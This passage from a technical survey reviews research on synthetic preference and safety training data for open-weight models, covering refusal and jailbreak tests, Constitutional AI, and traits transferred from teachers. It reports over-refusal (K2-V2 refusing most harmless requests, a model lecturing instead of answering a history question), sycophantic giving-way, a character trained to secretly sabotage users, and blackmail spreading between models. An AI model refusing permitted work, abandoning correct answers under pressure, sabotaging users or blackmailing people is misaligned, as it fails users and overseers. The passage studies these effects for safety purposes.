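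The final Instruct dataset includes 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Models made these by extending existing prompts with follow-up requests or adding earlier turns on related questions. The two responses in a pair differ only in the last turn, so it is clear which part the label refers to. Some pairs came from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, and others came from applying the same rule to two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5.

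In a fifth of the Qwen pairs, the chosen response was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, and a student trained on such pairs learns to be wordy. The Olmo team therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn pairs. This lowered some scores after DPO, especially in mathematics, but the more concise 7B model improved more steadily during RL and finished ahead. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs from Geng and colleagues, by contrast, the rejected responses were longer on average, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

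More pairs did not always improve results. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic-puzzle benchmark peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while the score on the 2024 AIME competition was still rising at that point. The team treated dataset size as a setting to tune. Adding pairs from one subject did not reliably help in that subject. Extra coding prompts, for example, made the model worse at coding.

In the MoAA comparison, a student trained on Gemma-2-27B's labels scored higher than one trained on GPT-4o's on two of the three benchmarks. An open-weight judge might therefore have worked just as well as GPT for labelling Olmo 3's preference pairs, but the Olmo 3 experiments did not include an open-weight judge.

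## Safety examples and refusals

The preference experiments described so far mostly measured how helpful a model is. Safety data also has to teach a model when to refuse, and the data that makes a model most helpful doesn't always make it safest.

### What safety data has to teach

A model should refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look similar, and keep doing both when a user pressures it or disguises a request. For example, it should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour but explain which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. Refusing a harmless request, such as the question about plants, is called over-refusal.

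A developer can easily meet one of these demands at the expense of another. Ettinger and colleagues tested K2-V2, a fully open model with 70 billion parameters, on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests written in the same style. K2-V2 refused 99.6% of the harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Its average score over six safety tests was still 88.5, the highest in its comparison group, because only two of the six tests penalise over-refusal.

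The definition of failure also matters, because checking for harmful content and checking for refusal can lead to different judgments of a vague or irrelevant response. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of how to control what a model refuses, runs both checks on the same responses, using the open-weight classifiers LlamaGuard for harmful content and WildGuard for refusals.

### Writing safety data from principles

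*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes how a model can write its own safety data using a short list of principles. A model that already follows instructions first answers a harmful request. The software then prompts it to critique that answer, for instance by pointing out anything harmful in it, and prompts it again to rewrite the answer based on that critique. The software picks a principle at random each time and can repeat the two steps on the revised answer.

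The original request and the final revision become an SFT example. To keep the model useful, the Anthropic team mixed in the model's answers to ordinary requests from crowdworkers. In a second stage, the model answers each request twice, and a judge picks the answer that fits a principle better. People write the principles and the requests, but not the answers or labels.

Having a model revise its own harmful answers should suit open-weight models well, since it needs no stronger teacher. But the model has to recognise the harm and know how to fix it, and small models often fail at one or the other.

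In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) applied both stages to Llama 3 8B. The model revised its answers to 10,000 provocative questions from HH-RLHF and was then trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs of its own answers. On a separate set of harmful requests, the share that got a harmful answer fell from 71% to 42%. The average MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46, mostly because of lower scores on the second turn of each conversation.

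The finished model also sometimes repeated a polite closing line many times. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of emojis, and concluded that small models write too poorly to improve themselves. But the experiment covered only one model, and removing the emojis might have fixed the problem. The experiment also depended on closed models, since GPT-4 wrote the initial instruction data and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair.

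One of Zhang's examples shows how the process can cause over-refusal. A user asks which bank robbers have been most successful over the years, and the model starts listing names. This is ordinary history, but the critique is that the question glorifies crime, and the revision replaces the list with a lecture on the seriousness of robbery. In the second stage, GPT-4o preferred an answer that declined on the grounds that the question would take too much research. Zhang did not test for over-refusal.

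In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested critique and revision without any training. They took four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, removed their tendency to refuse, and had each one answer 90 harmful prompts, then critique and revise its answers. The two Llama-based models improved the most, especially the one that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often failed to notice the harm, and some critiques suggested improvements to the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often noticed the harm but only added a warning, leaving the harmful content in place.

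Removing the refusals may have caused some of these differences. It hardly changed Llama's score on a test of everyday moral judgement, but it lowered Qwen's from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen still did well on multiple-choice questions about harm, so it seems to have kept the relevant knowledge without applying it in its critiques. An unmodified Qwen model might do much better.

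Larger projects have used similar methods. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the developers of Apertus aligned it with principles drawn from Swiss constitutional values.

### Training a character

A constitution can also describe a character. For *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters such as a loving assistant and a sarcastic one. The chosen responses for DPO came from the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air, which was given a constitution and answered prompts in character, and the rejected ones came from the student model, the one being trained, which answered the same prompts without the constitution. After DPO, the student generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, which became SFT data.

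To test how firmly a character held, the team let the original model answer a prompt and then asked the trained model to continue. A classifier predicted the character from the continuation. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.66 to 0.84 for the three students after DPO alone, and 0.86 to 0.95 after they had also trained on their own writing.

This shows that open-weight models can supply the data for a lasting change in manner, but it is weaker evidence about safety. Maiya and colleagues did not measure how often the students refused harmful requests, and GLM 4.5 Air, the teacher, was also the judge in several tests. Their method also worked for a character that secretly sabotages its users, so the outcome depends on the constitution's contents. The students mostly kept their general abilities, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions,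 fell from 54.7 to below 48 with both benevolent characters tested.

### "More is Less"

In character training, a stronger model writes every chosen response and the student writes every rejected one. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that such pairs work badly for safety. They gave the same SFT, half of it on safety, to six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then trained each model with DPO on pairs made in seven ways, always using the same 10,000 prompts from the public dataset SafeRLHF.

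The safety test had GPT-4o rate each student's answers to 100 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. An answer rated 5 counted as a failure. The table gives failure rates in percent.

| Preference pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that people chose, over the student's | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |
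| GPT-4o's answer over the student's | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| A larger model's answer over the student's | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
| Best over worst from the six small models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| Best over worst from 11 models, including GPT-4o | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| SafeRLHF's own pairs, labelled by people | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
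| Best over worst of the student's own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers. In the first three rows, nobody compared the two answers, and the label depended only on where each came from.

Every student model failed least often after training on its own answers. Training on pairs of one answer from the student and one from another writer led to almost four times as many failures on average. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the experiment with prompts from HH-RLHF.

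The source of the pairs made little difference on general tasks. The team built another set of pairs from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ran five tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Each model's average scores for the different sources were within two points of one another. Some individual scores varied more. Mistral v0.3, for instance, scored 50 on TruthfulQA after training on GPT-4o's answers and 39 after training on its own, but on MMLU it scored 37 and 43 respectively. None of the five tests measures chat quality, which varied most between datasets in earlier experiments.

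### Learning to tell the writers apart

Wang and colleagues argue that the student takes a shortcut. If GPT-4o writes every chosen response and the student writes every rejected one, any consistent difference in style distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones. The student can then lower the DPO loss by making GPT-4o's phrasing more likely, without learning anything about which requests to refuse.

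The loss curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few training steps when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, but fell slowly when they came from the student itself. DPO weights each pair by $1-e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the pair's loss, so a pair with a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing more about safety from it.

The team also trained a linear classifier, a very simple model, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. For the pairs with GPT-4o, it scored nearly all chosen responses close to 1 and nearly all rejected ones close to 0. For the student's own answers, the scores overlapped considerably. Across all six students and the datasets, failures were rarest when the classifier did moderately well. Pairs that are almost impossible to tell apart may contain too little information about safety. Razin and colleagues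 had also found that training on very similar responses can make a model refuse less often.

It is unclear which differences between the chosen and rejected responses the student learns from. One set of pairs had a failure rate of 51%. Three changes to this set, each applied separately, did not lower the rate by much. Matching the average length of the chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. If the student does use a shortcut, it isn't length, formatting or relevance alone.

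### How strong is the evidence?

Labeling is another possible explanation. The three worst datasets labeled the other writer's answer as chosen even if the student's was safer. A student that had already given a good refusal would then learn to avoid it. The failure rate averaged about 25% when a reward model chose from a mixed pool, compared with 55% for the three worst datasets. Using only the student's own answers lowered it by a further 11 points. Most of the improvement therefore coincides with better labels.

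This doesn't rule out the shortcut, because a mixed pool also makes the writer a less reliable clue. Separating the two explanations would require a reward model to label the pairs of GPT-4o and student answers. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their full table of safety results doesn't include it.

The test has only 100 requests, so small differences mean little. For Llama 3.1, the gap between 16% and 26% could be chance, but the gap between 16% and 56% could not. The requests are also direct, so they only weakly test how the students behave under pressure. The paper doesn't test for over-refusal either, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

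GPT-4o was the only grader for these failure rates. It probably didn't favour its own style, since the students trained on its answers did badly. However, the ranking changes under a simpler measure that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. By this measure, the pool of 11 models came first or tied for first with every student, with an average failure rate of 36%, against 54% for the students' own answers. Mistral v0.3, trained on its own answers, left out the refusal phrases 68% of the time, yet GPT-4o gave only 3% of its answers the worst rating. The other answers without those phrases might be tactful refusals or simply useless.

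Despite these doubts, the result is encouraging for open-weight data, because the student models that were safest on the main measure were trained without answers from GPT-4o. It is less certain that the result would hold for larger models.

### Safety after general preference training

Developers usually train on safety prompts together with many other kinds. Geng and colleagues ran six safety tests on the Tülu 3 student after DPO on their delta-learning pairs, in which a small model writes the chosen response and a smaller one the rejected response. Higher scores are better:

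| Preference data | General average | Refusing unsafe requests | Resisting jailbreaks | All six safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | 57.2 | 96.2 | 90.1 | 93.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 96.1 | 89.2 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 96.5 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
| Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o as judge | 63.0 | 95.6 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 96.3 | 74.7 | 85.5 |

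The students still refused unsafe requests about as often as before, but they became easier to jailbreak. Larger gains in general ability came with larger losses in safety. With only four datasets, this may be a coincidence, but a model that learns to follow instructions more closely may also follow more of the instructions in a jailbreak.

Geng and colleagues suspect that the Tülu 3 prompts, which all four datasets share, produce few useful differences in safety. For the Qwen 3B pairs, they add that the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model (resistance scores of 57.6 and 71.1), so the chosen responses may have taught the student less safe behavior. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B version, and its pairs still lowered the student's resistance by eight points.

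Olmo 3 shows a similar pattern at a larger scale. For the 32B Instruct model, Ettinger and colleagues report these scores after each stage:

| Safety test | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| HarmBench, a broad set of harmful requests | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| DoAnythingNow, a set of jailbreaks | 93.6 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak: harmful requests refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
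| WildJailbreak: harmless requests answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The average fell only slightly after DPO because two large changes largely offset each other. The model almost stopped refusing harmless requests, but it failed to refuse nearly half of the disguised harmful ones, up from about a sixth. Qwen 3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen responses, refuses only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests and answers 99.3% of the harmless ones. On this test, DPO moved the model closer to Qwen's behaviour on both harmful and harmless requests. The GPT-judged pairs in the same dataset could also have contributed to these changes.

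The average safety score of the 32B reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, did not fall during DPO, going from 64.8 to 65.3. The model refused about 17.5% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests both before and after DPO, so its refusal rate had little room to fall. An extended round of RL later raised the average to 83.6.

The low starting point may reflect a weakness in the open-weight teacher. The SFT data for Think and Instruct drew similar numbers of safety prompts from the same three public collections, but after SFT the 7B Think model averaged 65.8 and the 7B Instruct model 89.5. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers for Think. The Instruct data built on an older collection in which the team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with GPT-4.1 ones. The models also differ in whether they reason before answering, which could matter as much as the teacher.

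### Do these results conflict?

*More is Less* compares datasets but doesn't report how often the students failed before DPO, so pairs from different writers may have made the students less safe or may only have failed to make them safer. The delta-learning and Olmo 3 results instead compare the same model before and after training, so they measure how its safety changed.

The papers disagree mainly about direct harmful requests. After training on pairs from different writers, the students in *More is Less* failed to refuse about half of them, while the Tülu and Olmo students kept refusing nearly all of them. Safety prompts made up all of the data in *More is Less*, but about a tenth of Olmo 3's Instruct preference data. The source of the rejected responses also differed. In *More is Less* they came from the student, so DPO could directly suppress its existing refusals, whereas in delta learning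 they came from another model.

A direct test would be to train the Tülu student on its own answers to the same prompts, with a reward model choosing the pairs, and repeat the six safety tests. If resistance to jailbreaks still fell, the prompts or DPO itself would be a more likely cause than which model wrote the answers.

### Examples of when not to refuse

Self-generated pairs also need to cover harmless requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of safety training in many languages, found that instruction tuning made models harder to attack but also made them refuse more harmless prompts. Its preference data therefore includes pairs with a helpful answer as the chosen response and an unnecessary refusal as the rejected one. A fine-tuned version of Apertus 8B wrote both responses. If the model did not refuse a harmless prompt, the method forced a refusal to use as the rejected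 response.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a way to use a model's own answers in RL. Qwen3-4B answered each harmful prompt eight times, and the team dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, since these offered no contrast to learn from. A model can learn to exploit the classifier that scores it during training, so the team used two other open-weight models to measure safety afterwards. The team tracked the refusal rate separately and included 210 harmless prompts in the test.

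## Checking for traits the student picks up from its teachers

Developers test for refusals and jailbreaks because they expect problems there. A student can also pick up unexpected habits from its teachers, even when no single example in the data shows them. In that case, reading the data won't reveal the habits, and filtering may not remove them.

### Giving way when the user objects

The best-documented case is in Olmo 3. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects to it. After the model correctly answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objected without giving an argument, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. They averaged the results over 11 kinds of objection,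 from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. Every model got the same 1,000 questions, all of which it could answer correctly at first, so differences in knowledge can't explain the differences in how often models switched.

The 7B version of Olmo 3 Instruct gave in during 12% of these conversations after SFT and 32% after DPO. RL left the rate almost unchanged. Olmo 3's preference data consist mostly of two kinds of pairs, in equal numbers: Qwen 3 pairs, where the 32B model's response is chosen over the 0.6B model's, and GPT-judged pairs. When Blank and colleagues repeated DPO with only one kind, the rate was 35% for the Qwen pairs and 21% for the GPT-judged pairs. They then swapped the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the 0.6B model's responses counted as chosen, and the rate fell to 0.6%.

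Swapping the labels isn't a practical remedy, because it also teaches the student to write like a much weaker model. The student's accuracy on MMLU fell from 56% to 39%, partly because a fifth of its answers reached the length limit without naming an option. The comparison is still informative, because the two runs used the same texts and differed only in the direction of the preference.

Qwen 3 32B gives in only 13.6% of the time, so the student became far more sycophantic than its teacher. The delta-learning experiment with bold headings had a similar result.

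### Predicting the student's rate from its teachers

The size of the effect depends on both teachers. Suppose teacher $C$ writes every chosen response and teacher $R$ every rejected one. If someone sees two responses, $A$ and $B$, without labels, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $A$ is the one from $C$:

$$\frac{p_C(A)\,p_R(B)}{p_C(A)\,p_R(B)+p_R(A)\,p_C(B)}=\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(A)}{p_R(A)}-\ln\frac{p_C(B)}{p_R(B)}\right).$$

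This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward $r(y)=\ln\,[p_C(y)/p_R(y)]$. DPO on such pairs therefore rewards whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$, whether or not it makes the response better. Blank and colleagues approximate this reward for a single trait with

$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R},$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the two teachers give way. Qwen 3 32B gives way 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B, and $\ln 22.5$ is about 3.1. Two equally sycophantic teachers would score 0, and swapping the labels on the Qwen pairs gives −3.1.

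To test this predictor, the researchers trained 15 more students on the same prompts, using responses from different pairs of Qwen, Llama and Olmo 2 models. Across the trained models, the predictor accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$). The table shows some of the pairs, with each teacher's own rate in brackets. Before DPO, the student's rate was 12.5%.

| Teacher for chosen responses | Teacher for rejected responses | Log-ratio | Student's rate after DPO |
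|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.2 | 36.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen 3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
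| Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen 3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

(These rates come from the paper's appendix, which gives 38.1% for the original Qwen pairs where the main text gives 35%.)

The predictor works best at the extremes. Qwen 3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen 3 4B, yet the student's sycophancy rate doubled when the 14B model wrote the chosen responses and halved when the 4B model did. The teachers' relative sizes may explain these two runs, but they don't explain the Olmo 2 results, where the smaller model is more sycophantic and choosing its responses raised the student's rate.

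The results also depend on how the user objects. In six additional tests, the user named a specific wrong answer, for example by saying that an expert had chosen it. Olmo 3 7B gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO, so the increase disappeared. In these tests, Qwen 3 0.6B gave way more often than Qwen 3 32B (59% vs. 54%), which would make the log-ratio about −0.1 instead of 3.1. Perhaps the 0.6B model withstands vague objections only because it tends to repeat itself. Blank and colleagues consider the choice of pushback unimportant because the models' ranking stays mostly the same, but the order of the two teachers that Olmo 3 used is reversed. There was still some transfer, since the student with swapped labels gave way 82% of the time in these tests, compared with 99% for the student with the original labels.

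### Contrast and the number of teachers

SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the student's rate to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other training methods that use both chosen and rejected responses raised it to between 32% and 45%. Much of the increase from DPO and these methods therefore seems to come from the contrast between the two teachers.

Drawing pairs from many models also reduced the effect. More capable models tend to be more sycophantic and to write the responses that a judge prefers, which may be why the GPT-judged pairs raised the rate at all. But an average over many models is less extreme than a single teacher can be. Tülu 3's original preference data, which had responses from a varied pool of models and GPT-4o as judge, even lowered its 8B student's rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with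 ones from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

This is a weakness of delta learning, and the benchmarks on which the method averaged well did not test whether the student stands by a correct answer.

### Nothing obvious to filter out

Blank and colleagues could not find examples that teach sycophancy in Olmo 3's preference data, so they had none to delete. Only 4% of the preference pairs come from multi-turn conversations. A keyword search and an automatic rater found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of these showed a model abandoning a correct answer. A judge model rated how far each response agreed with the user's views, and found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. In pairs where exactly one response endorsed a user's false belief, that response was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so these pairs, taken individually, should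 make the student less sycophantic.

Subtler filters also failed. One compares the change in the model's internal activations during DPO with the difference between the two responses in each pair, and removes the pairs that match best. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs this way eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 did little to reduce sycophancy. The researchers also used a sycophantic system prompt to select the 25,000 Qwen pairs that should have taught sycophancy most strongly. Students trained on these pairs were at most three points more sycophantic than students trained on random pairs.

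The sycophancy signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. With 10,000 random Qwen pairs, the student's sycophancy rate was 14%, barely higher than before DPO. It was 27% with 50,000 pairs and 31% with 75,000. A developer could therefore discard more than 70% of Olmo 3's preference data and still get almost the same level of sycophancy.

### Brand preferences

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, found a comparable change in matters of taste. The most common answer among 102 models is Nike when a user asks for the name of a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when the user asks for recommendations and then for a single pick. The most common answer changed between the two ways of asking in 26 of 42 product categories, including web browsers, where it changed from Chrome to Firefox.

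Parikh then traced the change through the training stages of three open models. Parikh gave each model a short list containing the brand that models usually name, the brand they usually pick and a third option, then compared the probabilities of the first two. The usual pick's share stayed close to its base-model level after SFT, but DPO raised it by 24 points in Olmo 3 7B, 11 in Tülu 3 8B and 16 in Olmo 3.1 32B.

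The preference data contained almost no examples from which the model could learn these choices directly. In 260,000 Olmo 3 pairs, Parikh found only three chosen responses and one rejected response that named the usual pick when the prompt asked for a recommendation in one of the 26 categories. The change also extended beyond brands. When Olmo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto was 5% in the base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO.

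The student may pick up traits from the judges. DPO moved Tülu's brand recommendations towards GPT-4o's by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14) in cases where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model recommend different brands. Parikh had to query a later version of GPT-4o than the one that labelled the data.

This is weaker evidence of inheritance than the swapped labels in the sycophancy study, because Parikh did not retrain any model with different teachers or judges. The base models already tended to complete sentences of advice with the recommended brands, so DPO may just bring out an association from pretraining. The timing is also less clear for Olmo 3 7B, because its picks changed during RL rather than DPO when it answered freely instead of choosing from a list.

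### Subliminal learning

In both cases, the data are ordinary answers, so a habit could spread through tone or choice of detail. But Cloud, Le and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's preference even from data that seem unrelated to it, such as lists of numbers. They called this effect subliminal learning.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell the teacher in a system prompt that it loves owls. They then have the teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. They fine-tune a student, which starts from the same model as the teacher, on the remaining replies without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often answers "owl", and it may also mention owls in answers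 to unrelated questions.

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. For example, *Beyond Owls* (2026) notes that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, writing that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting parameters toward the teacher.

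A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. For an input $x$, let $J$ describe how sensitive the model's output is to each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student in the direction $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and

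$$\Delta\cdot J^{\top}J\Delta=\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves against the change that produced the trait, even if $x$ has nothing to do with the trait. For example, if a model has two parameters, with $J=(1,2)$ and $\Delta=(1,0)$, the outputs differ by 1 and the student moves in the direction $(1,2)$, which includes the teacher's change in the first parameter. A student with a different starting point might have sensitivities of $(-1,2)$. It would close the same gap by moving in the direction $(-1,2)$, away from the trait.

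The result covers one small step, whereas real fine-tuning takes many. The teacher's trait also often comes from a system prompt, not from changed parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference transferred. The directions differ between models. Adding Olmo 3's direction for a trait made Olmo 3 worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen 2.5 had written with that trait.

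### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of fine-tuning that needs much less memory than training the whole model. It freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a small correction:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of $r=8$, the matrices $B$ and $A$ together contain only 65,536. The factor $\alpha$ scales the correction.

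In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA fine-tuning. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, strongest in between, and absent when they trained all the parameters. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it did so in 13%, close to the untrained model's 9%.

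Feng and colleagues challenged the first part of this argument in November. Nief and colleagues had used a single learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the preference most strongly. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a model with only 160 million parameters.

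LoRA therefore isn't necessary, although it makes the effect appear with much less data. Feng and colleagues suspect that restrictions on training favour simple solutions, and that learning a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the data than memorising thousands of lists. A developer who fine-tunes lightly to keep the student close to its original behaviour may therefore make this kind of transfer stronger. The finding about system prompts still holds, since Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing.

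SFT datasets for alignment can easily exceed 500,000 examples. But they are only loosely comparable to the data in the experiments, where one teacher wrote all the lists under the influence of one strongly worded preference.

### The student may acquire a different trait

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, studied which of a student's preferences change when its teacher has a particular one. They gave teachers a favourite colour, animal or city, trained students from the same base model on the teachers' output, and measured how much the probability of each of 30 possible answers changed. In 75% of cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and it usually belonged to the same group, such as shades of red.

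For example, a student whose teacher favoured vermilion was only about 1.2 times as likely as a control student to answer "vermilion", but its probability of answering "red" rose more than 50,000-fold from a very low starting point. A test for vermilion alone would have found almost nothing. If more serious traits behave the same way, a developer worried about one habit, such as sycophantic agreement, should also test for related ones, such as flattery.

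### Transfer between model families

Most developers who use open-weight teachers train a student from another family, as the Olmo team did with Qwen. Subliminal learning in the strict sense seems to be weak when the families differ. Tang and colleagues trained many small students on number lists and compared each with control students whose teachers had no special preference. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students favoured the target animal more than any control did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among those students. Between Pythia and Olmo models, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. This is still more than chance would produce. Their strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability suffered.

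Ordinary text carries traits between model families more easily. Gemma 3 27B tends to write despairing remarks when users keep telling it that it is wrong. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had it answer 20,000 prompts like those in Olmo 3's SFT data, used a judge to remove every example with any trace of negative emotion, and trained a Qwen base model on the rest. The student still wrote more negative remarks than one trained on Llama's answers, though most were mild. Removing twice as many examples lowered its average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 on a scale of 0 to 10. In a similar experiment, Qwen's habit of denying politically sensitive facts passed to a Llama model despite filtering.

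Conmy also tested for blackmail, a more serious behaviour. Gemma 4 31B blackmails almost every time in a contrived scenario that gives it a motive and compromising information. An Nvidia Nemotron model's blackmail rate rose from 5% to 26% after it trained on Gemma's answers to the same 20,000 prompts. A Qwen base model showed almost no change after similar training, so transfer is hard to predict even with the same teacher. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that unexpected transfer from a teacher was a major cause of blackmail in an SFT-only version of Google's Gemini, and that filtering often works poorly.

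The most likely explanation is that the text still contains hints that filters miss. Feng and colleagues describe experiments in which a preference for a country or religion passed between model families even after researchers removed every reference to it that a judge could find. Later investigations found traces of the preference in the data. Answers that never mention Britain may still mention rain or fish and chips more often than usual. Sycophancy could pass from Qwen to Olmo in a similar way, through small differences in how the two teachers write, but nobody has identified those differences.

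### What a developer can do

Testing the teachers before they generate any data is the precaution that takes the least compute. The sycophancy test takes 11,000 short conversations per model, while Olmo 3 needed 125,000 responses from each Qwen teacher. For preference pairs, a developer has to test both teachers, because an unusually low rate of sycophancy in the teacher that writes the rejected responses can do as much damage as a high rate in the one that writes the chosen responses. The test should include several kinds of pushback, since the ranking of the two Qwen models reversed when the user named a wrong answer.

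Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy, and suggest that a realistic way to do this is to use a large pool of models with a GPT judge. Using a GPT judge would bring back the closed model that delta learning had made unnecessary, unless an open-weight judge replaced it. With several teachers, the judge is also the only influence shared by every label, which could be how Tülu moved towards the brands GPT-4o favours.

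Testing only the finished model isn't enough either, because it doesn't show which stage caused a problem. Olmo 3's sycophancy could be traced to DPO only because the team kept and released a checkpoint from each stage. A small trial run can give false reassurance, as the 10,000-pair experiment did. Testers should also vary the system prompt and ask indirect questions. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word but still brought up the teacher's favourite in everyday answers.

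If an unwanted trait appears, replacing the relevant answers may work better than deleting them. In Conmy's blackmail experiment, deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the blackmail rate at 26%. When Qwen 3.5 9B, which rarely blackmails, answered those prompts instead, the rate fell to 9%. This is probably because the student then trains on examples of different behavior in such situations, whereas deletion leaves it with only what it learned from the rest of Gemma's answers. Replacement requires knowing which prompts matter, and nobody has identified them for Olmo 3's sycophancy.

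## Training a model repeatedly on its own output

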